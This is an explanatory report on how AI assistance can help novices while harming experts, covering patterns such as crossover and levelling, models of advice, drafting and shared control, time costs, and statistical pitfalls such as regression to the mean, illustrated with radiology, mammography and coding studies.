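# AI assistance that helps novices and harms experts: how to detect it, report it and respond to it

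## What it means to help novices and harm experts

Software that helps people read X-rays, write code, draft letters or steer cars rarely affects all its users in the same way. Some assistance improves the work of less skilled users and worsens that of more skilled ones. The average over all users can then stay flat or even rise, so someone who looks only at the average will miss the harm to skilled users.

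Suppose an assistant helps people sort cases into two categories. Novices get 65% of cases right on their own and 75% with the assistant. Experts get 95% right on their own and 90% with it. Novices' mistakes therefore fall from 35 to 25 per hundred cases, while experts' mistakes double from five to ten. If a third of the users are novices and everyone handles the same number of cases, these changes cancel out and the average is 85% with or without the assistant. Someone who saw only that average would think the assistant neither helped nor harmed anyone. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the average would rise from 80% to 82.5%, even though the experts would still do worse with the assistant.

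"Novice" and "expert" here refer only to how well a person does the task in question without the assistant. Years of service, job titles and diplomas are sometimes poor proxies for this. A software engineer with twenty years of experience may be a novice with an unfamiliar programming library.

The assistance effect is a given person's or group's performance with the assistance minus their performance without it. In the example, it is +10 percentage points for novices and −5 for experts. Novices are one third of users and experts are two thirds, so the average effect is (1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 5) = 0. The size of each group's effect depends mostly on how accurate the assistant is and how often the group follows it when they disagree with it.

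### Crossover, levelling and amplification

The example is a crossover, meaning that the assistance effect is positive for novices and negative for experts. Two related patterns are levelling, in which no one does worse and novices gain most, and amplification, in which experts gain more than novices. The made-up numbers below use the same starting values for all three patterns.

| Pattern | Novices, without → with | Experts, without → with | Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Gap, before → after |
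|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 65% → 75% | 95% → 90% | +10 | −5 | 30 → 15 |
| Levelling | 65% → 82% | 95% → 97% | +17 | +2 | 30 → 15 |
| Amplification | 65% → 66% | 95% → 99% | +1 | +4 | 30 → 33 |

The last column, the change in the gap, does not show whether the assistant harmed experts. This change is the experts' effect minus the novices' effect, so it is negative whenever novices do better out of the assistant than experts do, whether the experts gained a little or lost. Crossover and levelling both cut the gap between experts and novices from 30 points to 15, a change of −15. If a study reports only a narrower gap, a reader also needs the experts' own scores with and without the assistant to tell whether they were harmed.

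Where scores have a ceiling, levelling would also be expected from a decent tool simply because experts have less room to improve. A person who already gets 95% right can gain at most five percentage points, while a person at 65% can gain up to thirty-five. A small gain among experts is therefore weak grounds for suspecting a loss.

An online experiment in Argentina provides a real case of levelling. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults answer a boss's email about a business problem, some with a chatbot and some without. The chatbot raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread) and the more educated group's by 0.834. The gap between them fell from 0.548 to 0.139. Both groups gained, so the gap narrowed without harming the stronger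 group on average, though education is only a stand-in for skill.

Writers do not always distinguish these patterns. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a levelling effect, where a system helps "novices more than experts", and a multiplier effect, where it widens the gap, which is another name for amplification. Its description of levelling also fits a crossover, since a tool that helps novices and harms experts helps novices more. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a large review of AI's effects on work, has the same problem. Its examples of narrowing gaps include two experiments on creative work in which AI helped the weaker participants while having "no or even a negative effect" on the most creative. This report most needs to distinguish no effect from a negative one.

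Experts are not always the group at risk. Cruces and colleagues mention a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, by Otis and colleagues, in which AI business advice had no significant average effect on revenues and profits, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. This is an extreme form of amplification, the reverse of a crossover, and it shows that an average can hide opposite effects on different groups. Most of the workplace studies that Cruces and colleagues list found larger gains among weaker or less experienced workers, but a summary of who gained most does not show whether the strongest workers in any of them lost something.

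### Three forms of assistance

An expert can come off worse in quite different ways depending on the kind of help.

When an assistant advises on a decision, it gives a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a mark on a suspicious patch of a scan, and the person decides. The advice harms experts when it leads them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The terms for how this happens are reliance, which is how often a user who disagrees with the assistant goes along with it, and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The classic example of this concern is reading mammograms with computer prompts.

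When an assistant drafts an essay, a legal memo or a block of code, the user accepts the draft, edits it or throws it away. There is often no single right answer, so the danger for skilled writers is that they start from something worse than they would have written and stay too close to it. In an advertising experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, an AI used as a "ghostwriter", doing much of the writing, lowered the quality of the more skilled participants' work. Used as a "sounding board" that gave feedback, it tended to help the less skilled without harming the experts' work. So even for one task, the pattern can depend on whether the user or the assistant writes first.

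Broader evidence supports treating advice and drafts separately. MIT Sloan (2024), announcing a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) by MIT researchers, reported that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. That comparison is not about skill, but it is a reason to check whether a result for advice also holds for drafts, and vice versa.

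In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same vehicle or robot at the same time, and their commands are combined. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines it more strictly, requiring that human and robot act together, continuously, on a dynamic task that either could do alone in ideal circumstances. This definition excludes decision support, because it helps a person perceive the situation but leaves the acting to them. It also excludes traded control, where the machine drives for a while and then hands over, as an autopilot does.

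The difference matters for experts because under shared control the joint action can differ from what either party would have done alone. Suppose a car averages the driver's steering command with the computer's. If the driver's command is ten degrees and the computer's is four, the wheels turn seven. If ten was right, the car goes the wrong way even though the driver judged correctly. Other designs apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the disagreement and push back. An expert can ignore an adviser's bad suggestion and lose only the time spent reading it, but has to actively counteract the computer's part of a blended command.

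### Worse accuracy, lost time and loss of skill

In the opening example, harm meant worse accuracy. For a draft, it would mean worse quality, and for a vehicle, it might mean missing its target by more or colliding with something.

Experts can also lose time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with the coding tools of early 2025. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well took longer on average with AI than without it, partly because they had to review and correct the suggestions. In an experiment on chest X-rays that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions took significantly longer and were no more accurate overall. Had they been slower but more accurate, the added accuracy would have to be weighed against the lost time. Because time and accuracy can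 change independently, a trial that records only one of them can make a trade-off look like a gain or a loss.

Loss of skill is harder to detect because it lowers the unaided score that evaluators use as a baseline. Suppose an expert scores 95% alone and 97% with an assistant, a gain of 2 points. After relying on it for some years, she scores 85% alone and still 97% with it. A new trial would show a gain of 12 points, but only because her unaided score had fallen. To detect the loss, an evaluator would have to compare her current unaided score with her earlier one, or with the unaided scores of similar people who never had the assistant.

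The evidence on this harm is mixed, and most of it concerns learning rather than forgetting. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses that result alongside trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, where assistance improved immediate performance but harmed unassisted performance afterwards, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In the Argentine experiment, however, people who had used the chatbot did no worse than the others once they had to work without it. These participants were mostly new to the material, so none of these results directly measures how fast an expert loses an established skill. Crowston and Bolici cite the closest case, a company whose accountants relied on an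 automated package until they could no longer carry out one of their accounting processes without it.

### Why a small loss among experts can matter more than a larger gain

Counting every case equally, as the opening example does, makes sense only if every mistake does the same harm. In many workplaces it doesn't, because work is not assigned at random. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds on a standard economic model of the firm in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass up whatever they cannot solve, which economists call management by exception. Where a hospital or an engineering firm works this way, experts get the hard cases, which are often the ones where an error does the most damage. In the example where novices handle a third of the cases, the ten-point gain and the five-point loss cancel exactly, so the assistant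 does more harm than good if an expert's error is even slightly more harmful than a novice's. With equal numbers of novice and expert cases, an expert's error has to be more than twice as harmful for the assistant to do more harm than good.

Experts also check other people's work, so an assistant can let more errors through even if it helps novices more than it harms experts. Suppose the novices in the example do 2,000 pieces of work, the experts review them all, and experts catch errors as reliably as they do the task itself. Without the assistant, novices get 700 wrong and the experts miss 5% of those, so 35 errors get through. When both groups use the assistant, novices get only 500 wrong, but the experts miss 10% of those, so 50 errors get through, even though the novices improved by twice as many percentage points as the experts declined. If only the novices used the assistant, 25 errors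 would get through.

That calculation may even be too favorable to the assistant. If the novice and the expert consult the same assistant, many of the errors that reach the expert will be ones the assistant made, and its advice is least likely to help with those.

Experts can also lose time checking work that novices do with AI. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a theoretical model of a firm in which experts spend time validating each task a junior worker did with AI guidance, and more time when they have to correct the AI's mistakes. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found something similar in open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared. Overall output rose, mostly thanks to less experienced contributors, but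 core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less code of their own.

Xu and colleagues compared programming languages that Copilot officially supported with ones it did not. The burden they describe fell on core developers because of what other people submitted, so an expert could bear it without using the assistant. The result is therefore not a strict crossover. A trial that tests each person alone, with and without the tool, would miss this burden, which is a reason to ask who reviews the work before deciding whose performance to measure.

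### The evaluator's tasks

Before collecting any data, an evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant helps novices and harms experts should predict which users it might harm, given how accurate it is and how people respond to it. The evaluator should then measure skill carefully, because a poor choice of who counts as an expert can produce an apparent loss by chance alone. With a sound measure, the evaluator can judge which existing trials in medicine, driving and robot control, coding, and writing and office work found real losses among experts and which found only smaller gains. The report should give the effects at each level of skill and the fraction harmed, which is the share of users or decisions that the assistance made worse. Finally, the evaluator should decide whether an override is enough protection. An override is any means by which a user can reject, correct, switch off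 or take over from the assistance, and it protects an expert only if she can tell when to use it and still has time to.

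## Predicting which users an assistant will harm

An evaluator can predict which users an AI's advice will harm before anyone runs a trial, using rough estimates of how accurate the AI is, how well the users perform without it and how often they defer to it. For AI that writes drafts or shares control of a task with the user, the prediction requires different quantities but is no harder to calculate. The prediction is still useful after the trial, because losses from bad advice occur in different cases from losses with other causes, such as time spent checking.

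### Advice on yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as whether or not to call a patient back for more tests. The user forms a view, sees the AI's answer and then decides. If the two agree, the user has no reason to change anything. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so switching to the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or causes one.

Let r1 be the chance that a user follows the AI in a disagreement when the AI is right, and r0 the chance that the user follows it when the AI is wrong. Then:

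Assistance effect = r1 × P(user wrong, AI right) − r0 × P(user right, AI wrong)

Each P is a share of all cases, and "user wrong" means wrong without the assistant.

Now suppose the user cannot tell good advice from bad, so that r1 and r0 are the same number, r. The AI's accuracy, a, is the share of cases that both get right plus the share that only the AI gets right. The user's accuracy, h, is the share that both get right plus the share that only the user gets right. Subtracting h from a removes the part they have in common, which leaves:

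Assistance effect = r × (a − h)

With a = 0.85 and r = 0.5, a novice at 65% accuracy gains 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.65), or 10 percentage points, and an expert at 95% loses 5 points. These are the gains and losses in the case-sorting example, so an AI whose accuracy lies between that of novices and experts is enough to produce a crossover if users follow it half the time.

Under this formula, harm begins when the user is better than the AI, so a stronger AI raises the skill level at which harm begins. If a rises to 0.90, the expert's loss shrinks to 2.5 points. At 0.97, she gains one point and the novice gains 16, so the pattern changes from crossover to levelling. A finding of harm therefore applies to the version of the AI tested and may not hold after an upgrade.

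The values of a and h have to come from the cases the user handles. Where juniors pass the hard cases up to an expert, an AI that gets 97% of the firm's whole caseload right might get only 80% of the expert's cases right, while she might get 88% right on her own. With r still at 0.5, using the AI would lower her accuracy by four percentage points, even though the AI is more accurate than she is on the average case.

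The size of the loss depends on how often the expert follows the AI. An expert at 95% who follows the 85% AI in only one disagreement out of ten loses one point instead of five. She may also be better than a novice at spotting bad advice, which would put her r1 above her r0. If the gap is large enough, she can gain from an AI less accurate than she is.

Mammography studies give a rough figure for r0 among professionals. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas of a breast X-ray with prompts, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe two linked studies that used a set of X-rays with an unusually large number of cancers the software had missed. Where the software had placed no prompt on a cancer, readers working without the software recalled 54% of the patients, while a separate but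 equivalent group using it recalled 33%. If the groups were equally able and readers took a missing prompt as advice not to recall, they gave up 21 of every 54 right answers, which puts r0 at about 39%. The product's label warned users against dismissing a finding because the software had not marked it.

Skilled users get more answers right on their own, so an assistant can turn more of their answers from right to wrong. Alberdi and colleagues cite an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which the errors that spelling and grammar software failed to flag harmed skilled users more than less skilled ones.

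If bad advice is what harms experts, they should do worse than they do alone only in cases where the AI was wrong, and their answers in those cases should have moved towards the AI's. Losses in cases where the AI was right, or among experts who hardly ever changed their minds, would count against this explanation and make distraction a better guess.

An evaluator can collect this evidence by recording each user's answer before and after the advice, but also needs answers from people who work without the assistant from start to finish. Alberdi and colleagues note that a reader who knows that prompts are coming may be readier to answer "no recall" at first, because the software will provide a second chance. Her first answers would then be worse than those she would have given without the software, and a before-and-after comparison would miss part of the harm.

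### Mistakes that the user and the AI share

An AI helps people most when it is right on the cases they get wrong. If it fails on the cases that people also find hard, it gives them little protection against their own errors. The table holds the AI's accuracy at 85% and varies only how much its errors overlap with the user's. The figures are per hundred cases.

| User | Overlap of errors | Cases advice could rescue | Cases advice could spoil | Effect if r1 = r0 = 0.5 | Effect if r1 = 0.8 and r0 = 0.2 |
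|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 65% | None | 35 | 15 | +10 | +25 |
| Novice, 65% | As much as possible | 20 | 0 | +10 | +16 |
| Expert, 95% | None | 5 | 15 | −5 | +1 |
| Expert, 95% | As much as possible | 0 | 10 | −5 | −2 |

The overlap makes no difference for users who follow good and bad advice equally often, because it removes as many cases from one column as from the other. It matters for users who have some ability to tell good advice from bad. The expert in the last column goes from a gain of one point to a loss of two, although her accuracy, the AI's accuracy and her skill at judging advice stay the same. If the AI makes every mistake that she makes, she can't gain from its advice even if she judges perfectly when to follow it.

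People and software can share errors without influencing each other, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this with a formula from reliability engineering. The chance that both miss something is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across cases, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The user misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, an average of 30%. The software misses 5% and 35%, an average of 20%. Both miss 9% of cases, and most of these are hard ones. The product of the averages is only 6%, and the covariance adds the other 3 percentage points.

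Strigini and colleagues also give an example of how a designer could go wrong by looking only at averages. Their numbers are invented but, they judge, realistic in scale. In ordinary use, 90% of cancers are easy to detect. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the software detects and 18% of those it misses, so the software's output makes little difference. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% of those the software detects and 90% of those it misses. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's miss rate on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers that figure only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1%.

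Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study in which 50 experienced readers had each judged 180 cases with and without prompts, and found that the software's errors were strongly correlated with the readers' errors. The software tended to mark cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to mishandle the ones they would have missed. The original study had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis suggested that the prompts helped less sensitive readers (those who caught fewer cancers unaided) with easy cancers and harmed more sensitive readers on difficult ones. We might expect this from the advice model. Weaker readers mostly missed the difficult cancers even unaided, so a missing prompt could do them little harm, but it could lead stronger readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. The reanalysis was exploratory, though, so this pattern is more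 a hypothesis than a settled effect.

An evaluator can look for shared errors before any user sees the assistant. The evaluator gives people the cases unaided, ranks the cases by how many people get each one wrong, and checks whether the AI's errors are concentrated among the hardest cases. If the AI fails about equally often on easy and hard cases, shared errors cannot explain much of an expert's disappointing result.

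A trial can show whether an assistant harms its users only if it includes unaided answers to the same cases. Without them, if readers do badly on the cases where the software fails, the software may have misled them or those cases may just have been hard. Strigini and colleagues point out that either could explain the gap between 40% and 90% in their example.

### Time spent prompting, checking and redoing

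An assistant that produces finished work replaces the time the task takes with the time it takes to ask for the work, read it and fix what is wrong. Suppose that prompting and checking take 20 minutes whoever does them, and that users throw away 40% of outputs and redo those tasks by hand. On average:

Time with the assistant = 20 minutes + 0.4 × time alone

A novice who needs 90 minutes alone finishes in 20 + 36 = 56 minutes with the tool, and an expert who needs 30 minutes alone finishes in 20 + 12 = 32. The novice saves 34 minutes and the expert loses two, although they use the tool in the same way and it fails them equally often. The expert loses time because the tool saves her only 18 minutes of her own work, which is less than the 20 minutes it adds.

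The break-even point is the fixed cost divided by the share of outputs the user keeps, here 20 / 0.6, or about 33 minutes. Anyone who can do the task faster than that alone is better off without the assistant. Better tools lower the threshold. If users had to redo only 20% of outputs, it would fall to 25 minutes, and the same expert would finish in 26 minutes, faster than working alone.

In practice the two users would probably differ in more than speed. An expert may write better requests and check outputs faster. She may also have higher standards, and if she rejects 60% of outputs she takes 38 minutes. A novice who notices few faults might reject only 10% and finish in 29 minutes, but this large time saving doesn't account for any errors he missed.

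This mechanism is one possible explanation for the slowdown that METR found among experienced developers. If it is correct, the assistant should slow an expert down on tasks she finishes quickly alone and speed her up on long ones, which an evaluator can check by comparing tasks within one expert's work. Screen recordings should also show her spending less time doing the work herself and more time prompting, waiting and reading. The explanation would be less plausible if experts lost as much time on long tasks as on short ones, or if they lost time while accepting nearly all of the assistant's output after a brief look.

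### Blended commands

The simplest form of shared control averages the two steering commands, but they need not have equal weight:

Command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × human's command

The weight α runs from 0, where the human has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a bend requires ten degrees of steering, and the machine steers six, a novice two and an expert nine. With α at 0.5, the novice's car turns four degrees and the expert's 7.5. The novice's error falls from eight degrees to six, while the expert's rises from one to 2.5. Averaging moves each driver's steering towards the machine's, which for the expert is further from the correct angle.

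There is an exception when the human and the machine err in opposite directions. If the expert had steered eleven degrees and α were 0.2, the blend would be exactly the correct ten. A small weight on the machine can thus help even someone who is better than it, by offsetting her error, but a large weight overshoots. At α = 0.5 the same commands give 8.5 degrees, which is further from ten than her own eleven.

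An expert who notices the pull can compensate for it. If the car averages her steering with the machine's, and the machine steers six degrees, she has to steer fourteen to turn the car ten. This works only while the machine's error stays the same. If the machine improves to nine degrees and she still steers fourteen, the car turns 11.5. She also has to know what the machine is doing, and Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proximal State Nudging* that operators may be unable to tell their own inputs from the automatic corrections.

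Srivastava and colleagues use a version of the same equation in which α is the chance of taking the machine's action at a given moment, so the system alternates between the two parties' actions instead of averaging them. They tested it with simulated students landing a simulated spacecraft. They report results at α = 0.1 because higher values did not improve assisted performance and made the students worse at landing alone. The simulated students were learners, so the study does not test whether assistance harms experts. It does show that giving more weight to the more capable party does not always improve the joint result.

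To find out whether blending is hurting experts, an evaluator needs a record of both the expert's and the machine's commands, not just the vehicle's path. If blending is the cause, the harm should occur when the expert's command is better than the machine's and the two are far apart, and it should grow as α rises towards 1. If experts do worse even when the two commands agree, blending is not the cause, since the average of two equal commands is the same command. The feel of the controls or the effort of watching the machine would be a more likely cause.

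### Starting from a draft

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to stay near its starting point. A skilled writer shows it when she stays too close to a weaker draft. She may improve the sentences without asking whether she would have made the draft's argument herself.

In a rough model, the quality of the finished work falls between that of the assistant's draft and that of what the user would have written alone. Suppose graders would give the draft 70 out of 100, a novice's own text 55 and an expert's 85, and that editing closes 40% of the gap between the draft and the user's own text. The novice's score rises to 64 and the expert's falls to 76. This has the same form as the advice formula, with the remaining 60% of the gap in place of reliance, and the assistant again harms users who are better than it is.

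The model probably makes drafts look worse for experts than they are. Someone who edits well can combine the draft's good ideas with her own and produce something better than either, which isn't possible when the answer is just yes or no. The draft can also save her time to spend on the difficult parts.

The order of work should matter if anchoring is real. Strigini and colleagues distinguish two ways of using software to read X-rays. In one, the reader examines the images alone, then looks at the software's prompts and reconsiders. In the other, she sees the images and prompts together, which is faster but may bias her. They judge that the first way better protects her ability to reach her own conclusion, though this is an engineering argument, not a measured result. They also doubt that readers would always stick to it. A writer could do the equivalent by making an outline before asking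 for a draft. This idea fits the advertising experiment in which AI hurt skilled writers as a ghostwriter but not as a sounding board, though those two uses differ in more than who goes first.

A direct test of anchoring would be to give experts drafts of different quality and compare their final texts with those of experts who had no draft. If experts anchor on the draft, a poor one should lower the quality of the final text, and the text should keep features of the draft that experts rarely produce on their own. Anchoring would look unlikely if the quality of the draft did not affect the final score. Experts may instead stop early because the draft looks good enough. Paying them for quality should remove most of that loss, but it should help less with anchoring, because anchored writers do not realise that they are holding back.

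### Guidance that experts do not need

Correct help can also get in an expert's way. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, in which instruction that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the material. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it through cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once, but organised knowledge in long-term memory lets a person treat many items as one. A beginner lacks that knowledge, so step-by-step guidance fills the gap and spares her trial and error. An expert given the same guidance has to match it against what she already knows, which uses up attention that she needs for the task.

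In a 1998 experiment by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, trainees studied electrical wiring from a diagram, either with explanations embedded in it or alone. Beginners who had the explanations did better by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a fault-finding test. After intensive training in the subject, trainees who had the explanations did worse on these tests, by 0.44 and 0.88. The trained group also rated the diagram alone as easier to process, as the cognitive-load account predicts. The samples were small, with 17 people in the first comparison and 30 in the second.

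These figures compare how much people learned from one lesson with how much they learned from another. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant is a comparison between a version that explains every suggestion and one that does not. Extending the result to work done with an assistant is an argument by analogy, but Kalyuga's definition of expertise gives it some support. Kalyuga counts as an expert anyone who is fluent in a narrow class of tasks, even a small child who is good at folding paper, which is close to defining expertise by unaided performance.

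Some experiments that Kalyuga reviews found no reversal. In a programming experiment, the advantage of worked examples (solutions set out step by step) over solving problems shrank with training from 0.90 to 0.23 standard deviations but stayed positive. Experts are also in much the same position as novices when the material is hard enough. In a chemistry simulation, extra pictures held back the more knowledgeable pupils when the material involved two quantities at a time, but helped everyone when it involved three.

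Researchers also disagree about why guidance harms experts. McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew a subject well got more from a sparse text than from a fully explained one, which they attributed to the sparse text making readers think harder. If so, guidance harms experts by leaving them too little thinking to do, whereas cognitive load theory implies that it gives them too much. Kalyuga notes that experts in similar experiments reported less mental effort with the minimal version, which favours the cognitive-load explanation.

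His review collects studies associated with the effect, so it is a poor guide to how often the effect occurs. *Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education* (Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled 35 studies of how medical students, teaching students and some working professionals learn to diagnose. Teaching that included examples had an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations among learners with little prior knowledge (12 studies) and 0.18 among those with more (six studies, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.67). The smaller gain for advanced learners looks like levelling. The interval includes a moderate loss, but the average is still a gain. Prompts, meaning hints about how to proceed, had a larger average benefit among the advanced learners (0.61 against 0.39), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

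So expertise reversal is a reasonable hypothesis about an assistant that explains everything, but a weak basis for assuming that it will harm experts. An evaluator could test the hypothesis by giving experts and novices the same correct suggestions, with explanations that appear automatically, on request or not at all. If the effect carries over to AI assistance, experts should do worst and report the most effort when explanations appear automatically, while novices should do best with them. If experts do equally well in all three conditions, or do worse only when the suggestions are wrong, the advice model is enough to explain the results.

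## Measuring skill without creating a false pattern

To check any of these predictions, an evaluator has to know how well each user does the task unaided. If a trial uses the same unaided test both to sort users into novices and experts and as the baseline for their assisted scores, it will tend to show a crossover even when the assistant has no effect.

### Why top scorers seem to get worse

A score on a short test reflects luck as well as skill. Whoever comes top is probably good at the task, but she has probably been lucky too, since luck helped to put her there. On a second test she keeps her skill but not her luck, so her score tends to fall. Whoever comes bottom tends to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its size depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people.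 If the assistant has no effect:

Apparent change = −(1 − reliability) × distance from the mean

With a reliability of 0.6, someone who first scored 20 points above average appears to lose 8 points (0.4 × 20), and someone who first scored 20 points below appears to gain 8.

Even a well-run trial can have a reliability that low. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of nine points, and each person judges 30 cases. The reliability is then about 0.6, and someone who gets all 30 right should expect to score about 92% next time. With 120 cases each, the reliability rises to about 0.86, and the false loss for someone who scored 20 points above average shrinks to under three points.

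The measured change combines this false change with the assistant's real effect. If the assistant raised that top scorer's score by three points, she would still appear to lose five, so levelling would look like a crossover.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which users made decisions first alone and later with an AI. The researchers used the unaided stage both to sort users by skill and to calculate their gains. The correlation between unaided accuracy and gain was −0.59, so weaker users seemed to benefit more. But if scores were equally spread out in both stages, then even if the AI had no effect, the correlation would be −0.45 on a test with a reliability of 0.6, and −0.59 on one with a reliability of 0.3. Without knowing the reliability, a reader can't tell how much of the pattern the AI caused.

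In a small trial, a few answers can produce a convincing crossover. In *An integrated system from microscopy to AI for real-time object detection*, a specialist in gynecological pathology fell from 80% to 75% accuracy with AI support, while two pathologists from other fields rose from 70% to 75% and from 65% to 80%. But two medical students who also started at 80% rose to 85%. If the test had 20 slides, as scores in steps of five points suggest, the specialist's score fell by only one slide. The researchers call these results purely descriptive.

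### Split sampling and the study of 140 radiologists

Split sampling avoids the false pattern by measuring a person's skill on one set of cases and the assistance effect on another. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how much difference split sampling can make.

In one study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patient cases. For each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fractured rib, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was present, sometimes after seeing an AI's probabilities. The reference answer was the average of five chest specialists' probabilities, and a radiologist's error was the distance from that average. The assistance effect was how much a radiologist's error fell with AI. Of the radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI and half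 without, and the other 33 read each of their 60 cases both with and without AI.

Yu and colleagues first deliberately ran the naive analysis, using all the unaided cases both to measure skill and to calculate the effect. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.357 points of benefit, and the slope was highly significant. The fitted line crossed zero benefit at an unaided error of about 9, well inside the radiologists' range of roughly 6 to 14. Anyone who trusted this result would have concluded that the AI harmed the more accurate radiologists and helped the rest.

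They then took one case at a time, calculated the effect using the radiologist's unaided reading of that case, and measured her skill on all her other unaided cases. A lucky reading could no longer both raise her measured skill and lower her apparent benefit. The slope fell to 0.077 (95% confidence interval −0.097 to 0.251) and was no longer statistically significant.

The algebra shows where the false slope comes from. A measured unaided error is a true error plus luck, and if luck is independent of everything else:

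Naive slope = [Cov(true effect, true error) + Var(luck)] / [Var(true error) + Var(luck)]

Here Var is the variance of a quantity across people, and Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the assistant does nothing, the covariance is zero and the slope equals 1 − reliability, as in the formula for the apparent change. Split sampling removes the luck term from the top of the fraction but not from the bottom, where it pulls the slope towards zero. To correct for this effect, called attenuation, Yu and colleagues divided the slope by the estimated reliability. Their correction implies a reliability of about 0.86 for all findings together but only 0.30 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The same radiologists reading the same X-rays can therefore provide a good measure of skill at one judgement and a poor one at another.

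Split sampling fails if luck on one case is linked to luck on the next. Suppose a radiologist reads all her unaided cases on a day when she is tired and her aided cases when she is rested. Leaving one case out doesn't help, because her other unaided readings also suffered. She will look less skilled than she is, and the improvement due to rest will be attributed to the AI. Spreading aided and unaided cases over the same sessions prevents this.

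The radiologists' backgrounds were no better than their unaided error at predicting how much AI assistance helped them. The figures below are average reductions in error for the 136 radiologists who answered a survey, so a negative number means that error increased.

| Grouped by | Effect in one group | Effect in the other | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.204 (six or fewer) | −0.002 (more than six) | 0.381 |
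| Specialism in chest radiology | 0.066 (no) | 0.121 (yes) | 0.808 |
| Experience with AI tools | −0.057 (no) | 0.138 (yes) | 0.472 |

The size of the AI's error did predict the effect. Radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The second estimate comes from only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 for the first. This pattern fits the advice model, in which losses should occur where the AI is wrong. It is not a clean test, because the AI's errors came from real cases, and the cases it got wrong may have differed from the others in other ways.

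Individual radiologists still responded very differently to the AI. Across all findings, the effects ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, even after Yu and colleagues pulled the noisier estimates towards the average to avoid exaggerating the spread. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6. So the AI probably harmed some radiologists, but an evaluator could not have identified them by their experience or their unaided error. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should have it.

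The supplement to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* contains one result that complicates the conclusion that skill is a poor predictor. For the same normal-or-abnormal judgement, the slope is 0.179, with a p-value of 0.038 after correction for testing 15 findings. On the fitted line, before correction for attenuation, the most accurate radiologists lose about four points and only the least accurate gain. That would be a real crossover, but it is one finding out of 15, and a straight line may fit badly at the extremes.

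### Later analyses of the same experiment

The 140 radiologists were part of a larger experiment with 227, all of whom Martin (2026) reanalysed in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Martin also left out each case in turn when measuring skill, but counted answers as right or wrong instead of measuring the distance between probabilities. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.339 percentage points less from AI, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

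The association doubled to −0.685 (p = 0.005) when Martin compared radiologists with equal calibration, meaning the same gap between average confidence and accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more, perhaps because they knew better when to defer to the AI. More accurate radiologists had less to gain, but they also tended to be better calibrated, which partly made up for this.

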